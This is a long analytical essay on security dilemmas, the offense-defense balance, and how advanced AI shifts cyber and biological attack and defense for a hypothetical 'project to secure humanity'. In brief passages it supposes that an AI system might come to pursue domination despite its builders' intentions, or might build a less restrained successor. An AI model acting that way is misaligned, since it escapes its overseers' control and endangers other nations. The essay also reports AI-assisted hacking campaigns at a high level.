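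The possibility of permanent domination also makes Mearsheimer's theory more realistic. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that the theory implicitly treats national survival as an absolute goal. In the example, that makes the loss infinite and the threshold zero, so any doubt is a reason to arm. Governments ordinarily accept some risk to their survival in return for other things, but they would have less room to do so if a project could dominate them forever.

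### The fear of being trampled

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this fear in the case of the United States. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but a government that believes it is might attack to stop a rival from gaining it. They ask how the United States could show that it would not trample other countries even if it could.

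Spending money to show good faith does not work in their model, because an aggressive builder will spend as much as a restrained one would. It wants to avoid an early war at least as much, since peace gives it time to gain the advantage and use it. Kydd's game has the same difficulty. If each side is 80 percent sure the other is trustworthy, an expansionist will pretend to cooperate unless the first-round stakes are at least 1.6 times those of the second. When the second-round stakes are permanent domination, few early gestures could be large enough.

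A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. If the penalty exceeds what an aggressive builder would gain from trampling, even that builder holds back, and the rival no longer needs to know whether the builder is aggressive. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage may no longer care what foreigners think. Patell and Guest suggest putting AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Losing chips worth an enormous sum today might still be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and that country might be able to take them back by force.

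They also consider ordinary measures, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. None would be enough alone, and some could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead others to expect such weapons.

Their more hopeful argument is that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use the advantage to trample others. If the rival puts these chances at 30, 50 and 20 percent, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, it sees only a 3 percent chance of being trampled. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack, since attacking would hurt the rival far more than arming would. By the figures in the worked example, though, a 3 percent chance would still be enough to make the rival arm against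 a permanent loss.

### Leaders and AI systems that may change

Today's leaders can signal their own intentions, but their successors may have different ones. Patell and Guest show that even a believable promise fails if the chance that a restrained government later turns aggressive exceeds the loss from fighting now divided by the loss from being trampled. That chance grows with each change of leadership. A rival might be certain that the present leaders are security seekers but think that each change has a 2 percent chance of bringing in an expansionist. Over ten changes, the chance of at least one expansionist is about 18 percent. Time can also help if the rival expects to catch up, because the promise then has to last only until it does.

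AI systems give rivals a reason for doubt that remains even if a project's leaders are sincere. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse particular requests, and a system that respects other countries' sovereignty might help to build a successor that doesn't. If the rival in the worked example has a 2.4 percent suspicion of the builders and sees a separate 5 percent chance that their AI will come to pursue domination even if they mean well, its total fear is about 7 percent. Better evidence about the builders' intentions could reduce that total to no lower than 5 percent.

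One remedy would be to fix the aims of AI systems so firmly that each generation passes them to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could make dangerous mistakes impossible to correct and could preserve bad principles. The builders would have to choose between assuring foreigners that the systems will never change and keeping the ability to repair them. Techniques for verifying what an AI system will do might ease that choice, but they are immature.

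### How China and the United States read each other

There is little public evidence about how American and Chinese officials interpret each other's AI aims. The most direct example concerns AlphaGo, which reached superhuman play at the board game Go. Its developer, DeepMind, is based in Britain and owned by Google's parent company. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If they saw a board-game program that way, a privately run project to secure humanity could not expect foreigners to treat it as private. The Pentagon's recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI give them more reason to connect AI companies with the American state.

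On the American side, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026). A common fear was that authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance and to manipulate their populations into war. Because this fear is about a type of government, people can hold it without evidence about a particular Chinese program. The Quincy Institute criticizes a broader American tendency to see China as a vaguely defined existential threat bent on global domination. Chinese documents do little to correct that impression. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* notes that the party wants "world-class forces" by mid-century but doesn't explain whether that means modern equipment or the ability to defeat the United States in a regional war.

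With advanced AI, a rival might have a fair idea of what the project's leaders want but very little idea of what they have built. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could infer roughly what leaders said in a secret meeting, while a major advance made inside a data center might be invisible from outside. Mearsheimer assumed the opposite, that governments can count weapons but cannot know each other's intentions.

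## Measuring whether attack or defense has the advantage

A government that doubts a rival's intentions can still feel secure if the rival would find it very hard to take anything from it. How hard this would be depends on the offense–defense balance. Jervis says the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Conquest is rarely that easy, so *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual.

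### Cost and timing

Jervis splits the balance into two questions. The first, which matters most for arms races, is how much a government must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second, which matters most for crises, is whether it is better to strike first or wait, given the forces both sides already have.

Jervis illustrates the relative cost of attack and defense with the anti-tank missiles of the 1970s, which sold for about $20,000 when a tank cost half a million. If, hypothetically, it took ten missiles to stop a tank, defense would cost 40 cents for each dollar of attack. Early studies of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war suggested that such weapons had restored the defense's advantage, but later studies left Jervis unwilling to say whether they had.

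*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has deployed forces worth $100 billion and an attacker would need forces worth $300 billion to beat them, the ratio is 3.

A government is then safe as long as its rival's forces are worth less than *R* times its own. When *R* is 3, one government's forces can be worth more than twice its rival's and both are still safe. When *R* is 1.2, they have to stay within 20 percent of each other. If *R* falls below 1, each needs more than the other has to be safe, so they can't both be safe, and equal forces leave both exposed.

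To calculate the ratio, Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they could, so that a blunder doesn't count as a change in the balance. They keep wealth and military skill separate from the balance for the same reason. They also measure the balance between particular pairs of states, because an army that could cross a plain may be useless against an island. The analyst must also specify what the attacker is trying to take, since taking a border province costs less than taking a whole country.

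Distance can make both sides safer. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each navy would have the advantage in its home waters. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." The Philippines, an American territory close to Japan, remained exposed.

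A defensive advantage does little to protect a much weaker side. A project to secure humanity that had ten times a rival's forces could overcome that rival even if *R* were 3. Outsiders therefore need to know how large the project's lead is, as well as whether defense has the advantage.

On timing, Van Evera gives the example of a surprise attack that turns an attacker's force ratio of 1 to 2 into 2 to 1. The surprise achieves little if attackers need a ratio of 3 to 1 to conquer, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5 to 1.

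A government in a crisis also has to guess whether the other side will strike. Suppose that being struck first would mean a loss of 100, striking first a loss of 40, and peace no loss at all. Striking first is better if the government thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives the government more reason to expect an attack. But if defenses are so strong that striking first would mean a loss of 90 and being struck first a loss of only 60, waiting is better even if the government is certain it will be attacked.

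Measures of cost and of the incentive to strike first can give different results. Britain and Germany ran an expensive battleship race, yet neither fleet had to rush out of port in 1914, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ships at their bases. Governments can also change the incentive to strike first without buying anything. In 1941 the United States moved its fleet forward to Pearl Harbor and bombers to the Philippines, which made it easier for the United States and Japan to attack each other.

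### Why some arms races stop

Jervis argues that when defense has the advantage, each reaction in an arms race can be smaller than the one before. If one side adds 10 units of forces, and each side then answers every unit the other adds with *k* units of its own, the reactions shrink when *k* is less than 1.

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addition | 10 | 10 | 10 |
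| Second | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 2.5 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Tenth | 0.02 | 3.9 | 51.6 |
| Total in the end | 20 | 100 | No limit |

When *k* is below 1, the total settles at 10/(1 − *k*). A stable spiral can still be very expensive, as when *k* is 0.9 and the total settles at 100. When *k* is above 1, each step is larger than the last, and the race continues until one side runs out of money, gives in or attacks.

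If a government wants only to restore the safety it had before, *k* is 1/*R*. A *k* of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2, and a *k* of 1.2 to a ratio of about 0.83. Frightened governments add more. Van Evera observes that states plan for the worst when they can't see what a rival has, because spending too little could be fatal while spending too much is only wasteful. If each side assumes that the other's true additions are 2.4 times what it can see, a *k* that should be 0.5 becomes 1.2, and secrecy keeps a race going that would otherwise have stopped.

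If the two sides react unequally, the product of their two values of *k* determines whether the race ends. If one side answers each unit with 1.2 and the other with 0.7, the product is 0.84 and the race ends after the two have added about 138 units between them. One restrained party can therefore stop a spiral without the other's agreement, provided it can accept having the smaller force.

Real governments react less mechanically than this, because elections and budgets affect their decisions and leaders may change how they react halfway through. Even so, Jervis thinks the arms race theory of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who used similar equations, fits Europe before 1914 quite well.

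### The belief in the offensive before 1914

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and in 1870 it captured the French emperor within seven weeks of the war's start. Most European leaders came to expect the next war to be like these. By 1914 every continental great power planned to open with an attack. Germany meant to beat France before Russia could bring its full army to the frontier, and France adopted the highly offensive Plan XVII in 1913. That year General Joseph Joffre argued that France needed a larger standing army because reservists would take three or four weeks to mobilize, and the outcome would be settled by then.

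Van Evera calls this belief the "cult of the offensive." Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), traced much of it to the general staffs. An army that attacks chooses the time and place, so its officers can plan in detail and keep politicians out of the planning. Attack also justifies large budgets and brings prestige. Snyder thought these professional interests led planners to favor attack more strongly than the evidence warranted.

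The belief that attack had the advantage affected the crisis of July 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German support, tried to crush Serbia before the other powers could intervene. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, partly for fear of being caught unready. Germany's plan required its troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days, so German leaders believed they could not mobilize and wait. They declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France two days later. Van Evera argues that Britain and France felt unable to restrain their Russian ally because it defended itself by attacking and they could not let it be beaten.

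The navies are a useful comparison because they served the same governments in the same crisis. Jervis points out that both navies, safe in their harbors, prepared to defend, and neither rushed as the armies did.

The war soon proved the generals wrong. By the end of 1914, trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland. Machine guns, fast-firing rifles and barbed wire made any assault extremely deadly, and railways let defenders bring up reserves faster than attackers could advance on foot. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the Somme, the British army suffered about 57,000 casualties. Four and a half months of fighting there moved the front about six miles. Jervis thinks if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. War might still have come, but governments would have felt less pressure to act quickly.

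Keir Lieber disputes the German part of this story. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), he uses documents that became available after the Cold War to argue that German planners did not expect a short war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had warned the emperor years earlier of a long and exhausting struggle against whole nations. If Lieber is right, German leaders chose war knowing that conquest would be hard, so a mistake about the offense–defense balance does not explain their choice.

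His evidence weakens the claim that Germany expected an easy victory more than it weakens the claim about timing. A general can expect a long war and still think that the side that moves first will fight it on better terms, and Moltke's plan depended on reaching Liège early. The government as a whole also did not prepare for the long war Moltke feared, and it set up an office to manage scarce raw materials only after the fighting began.

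Scott Sagan raised a different difficulty in 1986. He argued that Germany and France needed offensive plans to help their allies. If Germany had stayed behind its frontier, Russia could have sent much more of its army against Austria-Hungary. Van Evera accepts the general point that a state may need offensive forces to protect others. The more promises of protection a government makes, the more its army will resemble an aggressor's, so the forces of a project that promised to protect every country from dangerous laboratories would look very much like an aggressor's.

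### Tests on other cases

Van Evera tested offense–defense theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For each period in Europe, he judged whether military technology and diplomacy favored attackers or defenders, and which side leaders believed had the advantage. He also gave each period an overall rating.

| Period | Actual balance | Believed balance | War among great powers |
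|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | Offense | Offense | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Offense | High |
| 1919–45 | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war follows the real balance loosely and the believed balance very closely. The fit is impressive, but he rated only eight periods, and he did so himself, knowing which had been violent. The believed and real balances differ only in 1890–1918, so his evidence that belief matters more rests largely on the First World War, where Lieber's objection applies.

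The Chinese case covers 722 to 221 BCE. Early on, the states of Tsin and Ch'i fought three great battles, and the defender won each time. Mass infantry then replaced chariots, armies grew enormously, and better siege engines made forts easier to take. About two hundred states were reduced to seven, and Ch'in conquered the other six in nine years. War grew more frequent and much crueler over the same period. Van Evera considers this a weak test, because too little is known about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes.

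Over two centuries, the United States, protected by two oceans, fought three wars against other great powers, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany fought an average of five. This fits the theory too, though Van Evera admits that democracy or the lack of shared borders might explain it just as well.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, examined a longer stretch of European history and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he found that the frequency of war across broad periods runs counter to the theory's predictions. In the eighteenth century, for example, strong fortresses and slow supply trains made conquest difficult, yet the great powers fought one another repeatedly.

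Fearon's reason was that when conquest is easy, a war can end in total defeat, so governments ought to be more careful about starting one. Van Evera accepts this logic but says very few leaders in history have reasoned this way. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) complicates the prediction further with a model in which states become worse off as the offensive advantage grows from a low level, but better off again beyond some point.

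Karen Ruth Adams's *Attack and Conquer?* (2003) tests offense–defense theory statistically, using the record of the great powers from 1800 to 1997. She separated deterrence, where an attacker expects unbearable punishment, from defense, where it expects to be stopped, and compared how often states attacked and conquered one another when technology favored offense, defense or deterrence. Attack and conquest were more common in the periods she classed as favoring offense, though according to a review from Air University Press, the theory was not equally reliable across all her results. Her study has many more observations than Van Evera's, but technology changed only a few times in two centuries, so the yearly figures are far from independent.

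In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces affects the outcome of battles more than the weapons they have. By 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while others fired to suppress the enemy. Defenders learned to defend in depth and keep reserves behind the line.

Two of Biddle's cases contradict the usual expectations. In March 1918, when defense was supposedly at its strongest, the Germans attacked with hardly any tanks, broke through the British line and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and a huge bomber force, and gained only about seven miles. Biddle attributes much of the difference to how the defenders were deployed, because the British in 1918 had too many men too far forward, while the Germans in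 1944 had built deep positions.

### Is there one balance to measure?

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy criticized scholars for using "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things. Some meant the ease of taking territory, while others meant the relative cost of weapons, the advantage of striking first, or the features of a weapon. They also disagreed about which centuries favored attack. Levy thought the concept was too vague to be useful in a theory.

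Vagueness can also make the theory true by definition. Van Evera counts alliances and the willingness of neutral states to intervene as parts of the balance. This helps him explain the wars of 1859 to 1870, when armies had no great new advantage in attack but Britain and Russia stood aside and let others expand. But with these factors included, "war is more likely when conquest is easy" means little more than that states attack when nobody is likely to stop them. Richard Betts called this broad version of the balance a "gross megavariable." A narrow definition that includes only weapons and geography is less likely to be circular, but it cannot explain why Prussia had such a good opportunity to expand in 1866.

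Lieber addressed the problem of weapons that can serve both attack and defense in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), which examined railways, the revolution in small arms and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that neither the fighting nor leaders' decisions consistently followed analysts' usual assumption that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Tanks, for example, can lead an invasion or move quickly to close a gap in a defensive line. France and its allies had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 and still lost in six weeks.

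In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) finds most of the standard criticisms of the theory unpersuasive. He had argued in 1995 that the theory doesn't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones, only asking whether a new weapon changes the relative cost of attack and defense. A weapon used by both attackers and defenders can change that cost if it helps one more than the other. The criticism that defense always has the advantage is no more persuasive, because an attacker who needs three times the defender's forces is much less dangerous than one who needs 1.2 times as many.

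Glaser and Kaufmann reply to Biddle by pointing to their assumption that both sides use their forces well. On that assumption, France's defeat in 1940 would reflect poor use of its tanks, and the balance might still have favored the defense. This keeps military skill out of the definition, but armies often fight badly, so a balance calculated for good ones may not predict who wins, and it will not reassure leaders who know their own army's faults.

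Lynn-Jones recommends measuring several offense–defense balances, for particular regions and pairs of states, instead of a single overall one. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) similarly argues that technology has to be judged in its geographic setting. An armored force that can overrun a neighbor across open country may be unable to cross a strait. This approach is more practical for assessing a project to secure humanity, because the balance between the project and a large nuclear power will differ from its balance with a small state, and neither is much help in assessing cyberattacks or pathogens.

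### Common errors and their signs

Leaders most often misjudge whether attack or defense has the advantage because they expect the next war to be like the last one. Europeans in 1914 expected a war like that of 1870, and the French in 1940 expected one like that of 1916. One sign of this mistake is that leaders explain away new evidence. Trenches and machine guns had caused terrible losses in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, yet many European observers came home convinced that determined infantry could still break through.

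Another mistake is to credit the weapons with an advantage that came from one side's skill or wealth. A simple check is to imagine the two armies trading equipment. If the same side would probably still win, the weapons did not determine the outcome, and the outcome is weak evidence about the balance between better-matched opponents.

Analysts can also misjudge the balance by looking only at assaults. In 1914 Germany seized most of Belgium and part of northern France before trench lines formed, and strong defenses then helped it hold that territory for four years. Strong defenses can make a quick seizure more attractive if the attacker can build them on captured ground. A project able to seize the world's main chip factories in a day and hold them easily would frighten other governments even when defense generally had the advantage.

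People with an interest in the answer tend to overestimate the threat. Van Evera notes that armed services are prone to inflate threats, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them. He counts only two times since 1789 that an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power, and France was the victim both times. Austria-Hungary thought it was close to collapse before 1914, then held out for four years of war. These cases suggest that great powers exaggerate their danger, although some may have survived because their fears made them arm and find allies.

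Overrating the defense is dangerous too. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union expected any German attack to move slowly and suffer heavy losses. This made them calmer in a crisis than the governments of 1914 had been, but it also gave them less reason to unite against Hitler, who could then hope to defeat them one at a time.

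## Estimating the balance of attack and defense in cyber, biological and drone warfare with advanced AI

Advanced AI can help both attackers and defenders. The same system can search a program for flaws for a developer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to exploit them. If defenders gain more, a project to secure humanity can be less threatening, because vaccines and secure software reduce the need to raid laboratories.

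### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of attack costs to defense costs, which analysts often treat as fixed, can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is almost useless because the enemy can walk around it, but extending it along the whole border may make it very hard to pass. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium.

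In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. It needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and it gains nothing from putting more than one unit of force at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. When the two sides have equal forces, the model gives these results.

| Force on each side | Defender's force at each point | Force that breaks through |
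|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As two opposing armies grow, the attacker can at first push more troops through gaps in the defense. Once the defender is strong enough at every point, the attacker's extra troops no longer help. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever the defender can eventually cover every point of attack well enough to stop an attack there. Two governments in an arms race might therefore pass through a dangerous period and end up safer than when they started.

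### A program with 100 flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds 100 × *p* flaws. The defender misses a share (1 − *p*) of those, so the attacker has 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) zero-days.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender has missed |
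|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | About 1 |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, the defender's search does little good. At *p* = 0.1, it reduces the attacker's total only from 10 to 9. Eric Rescorla made a similar argument in 2005, when he questioned whether looking for security holes was worthwhile. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

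Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do. If the defender already knows 80 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, at *p* = 0.5 the attacker has 10 usable flaws instead of 25.

The example assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a share *f* of those flaws before an attack, the attacker has 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) usable flaws. When *f* is below one half, this number keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so better tools on both sides always favor the attacker. Faster discovery eventually helps defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find before an attack.

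The example also assumes that the program never changes. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even repairs can introduce new flaws. They also question the assumption that defenders will invest as attackers do. If attackers find 90 percent of the flaws and a defender finds only 10 percent, the attackers can use 81 of every 100 flaws.

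### Discovery and repair in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. Fixing flaws has been much slower. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to collect 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629.

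That is a repair rate of about 12 percent. In the 100-flaw example, if both sides find 90 percent of the flaws and defenders repair only 12 percent of what they find, the attacker has 80 flaws to use, instead of the 9 left when defenders repair everything they find. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes will follow and leave the attacker with fewer flaws. But the comparison counts a flaw as repaired once a fix is published, even though users stay vulnerable until they install it.

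The repair rate is improving, but the backlog is still growing. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes, or 6 percent, by May 22, 2026. The repair rate roughly doubled by November, while the number of reported flaws without a fix rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. The company publishes details of a flaw only after a waiting period, which makes its results hard to check but gives maintainers time to act.

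A defender with enough staff can do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to the trade outlet CyberScoop. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Other systems take much longer to update. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the code underlying most server firmware, the software built into a machine's hardware. The fix could take months to reach affected machines.

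Removing unneeded code can help defenders before anyone finds the flaws in it. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales poorly because each repair reveals nothing about the rest. Rohlf uses AI to map which parts of a program an outsider can reach, then removes or restricts those a particular user doesn't need. Flaws remain, but they are harder for an attacker to reach.

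### Who gains from AI in cyber conflict

Attackers are using these tools too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding system to target about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the system's work because it sometimes invented results.

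Models have improved quickly since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, but within months Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

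Models that anyone can download are not far behind the strongest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, on a simulated network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed the exercise in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

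Cheap attacks threaten poorly resourced organizations most. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Many such firms have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. If an attempt costs £5,000 in skilled labor, a criminal won't bother with a firm that would yield £500 on average, but the same firm is worth attacking if an attempt costs £65.

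These firms can still protect themselves against many attacks. The AI campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski review exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, and tended to be fairly easy to detect. For now, small groups have the advantage over organizations that neglect basic precautions, but not over society as a whole. They could still do a great deal of damage, because hospitals and water suppliers can be among these organizations.

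Between states, access to the best models matters more than average security. If two states use software with 100 flaws, and one state's tools find 90 of them while its rival's independently find 30, the first state can expect to know of 63 flaws that its rival has missed, and the rival only 3 that the first has missed. A project to secure humanity that kept its best models to itself would create this kind of gap even if it used them only for defense. It could reduce the gap by quickly sharing fixes with everyone.

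Governments can easily lose access to another country's AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and users in allied governments lost them without warning. A government that depends on another country's AI to defend its networks may fear losing it almost as much as it fears an attack.

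### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification could leave fewer flaws for either side to find. A programmer writes a precise statement of what a program must never do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program cannot do it. The proof covers every possible input within its stated limits, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Until recently, such proofs took experts years, and the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

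Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem, and sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof was possible. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and cover compiled code, the form in which a machine runs a program.

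The guarantees cover only 239 test programs, each of which feeds inputs to part of a library (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Within a model of Linux on RISC-V chips, no input under 64 megabytes can make these programs crash or misuse memory. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week after that article, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the chip type may not be an obstacle for long.

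A proof removes flaws whether or not anyone has found them. If proofs eliminated 70 of the 100 flaws in the example, both sides would search for the other 30, and at *p* = 0.5 the attacker would have 7.5 to use instead of 25. Once users had the verified version, they would also be safe from those 70 without racing to install repairs.

A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a program proved never to crash may still show one customer's records to another. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the method but notes that verified systems can still have bugs. Many of the remaining bugs will be logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should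 behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proofs about code also cannot stop a caller from persuading an employee to reveal a password.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting formal verification with small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, where the risk is lower, and using other measures for larger programs and for organizations with few resources. Starting there makes sense for defending society, because one verified library can protect thousands of firms that would never verify anything themselves.

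### Biological attack and defense

A pathogen can spread from a single release, so one success may be enough for an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts. The test measures advice and not manual skill, so it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. But the results suggest that a shortage of expert advice will protect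 society less than it used to.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, see no sign that AI already allows small groups to threaten society's survival, but add that this may reflect only the current state of the technology. If AI does come to allow this, biology would be the clearest case for Bostrom's hypothesis that some discoveries make mass destruction too easy. An attack would cost a small group far less than defense would cost society, but society can afford to spend thousands of times as much as the group.

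Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design, but they can protect the air that people breathe, which works against many airborne pathogens without anyone knowing in advance which one is coming. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders then have to cover the places where people share air, which is a large but finite job, instead of every possible pathogen.

If each infected person would infect *n* others without precautions, an outbreak shrinks when precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*n* of infections. That threshold is 67 percent when *n* is 3 and 90 percent when *n* is 10. Suppose masks halve the number of infections, and ventilation and air filters prevent 40 percent of the rest. If *n* is 3, each infected person then infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out, but if *n* is 10, each infects 3 others and the outbreak keeps growing.

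Better masks can cut infections by more than half. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 mask lets in at most a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air. It is harder to have enough good masks when an outbreak begins and to persuade people to wear them at home as well as at work. Protecting essential workers, such as nurses and power station staff, matters most in a severe pandemic because everyone else's survival depends on their work.

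Early detection makes the other defenses more effective. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected fifteen days earlier is 32 times smaller. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers without knowing in advance which pathogen they will find. The hardest case is a pathogen that infects people long before it causes symptoms. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981, and masks would not have stopped it.

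Vaccines usually arrive too late to stop the first wave. In 2020 a Covid-19 vaccine entered human trials about two months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not approve the first widely tested vaccines until December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. An outbreak that doubled every three days without slowing would go from one person to the whole world in about that time, so even a 100-day vaccine would depend on masks, clean air and detection to slow the spread.

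Defenders in biology could therefore gain the advantage without any new science if governments bought the defenses. Generous and colleagues warn that governments have been deeply reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear. Until governments buy these defenses, a small, capable group would have the advantage over society, although few such groups may exist.

A contagious disease is a poor weapon for a state trying to conquer another, because it cannot hold territory and may spread back to the country that released it. A state that had secretly protected its own population would have less to fear from that spread, so other countries could be more suspicious of a large vaccination program if they had no access to the vaccine.

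### Drones and the cost of interception

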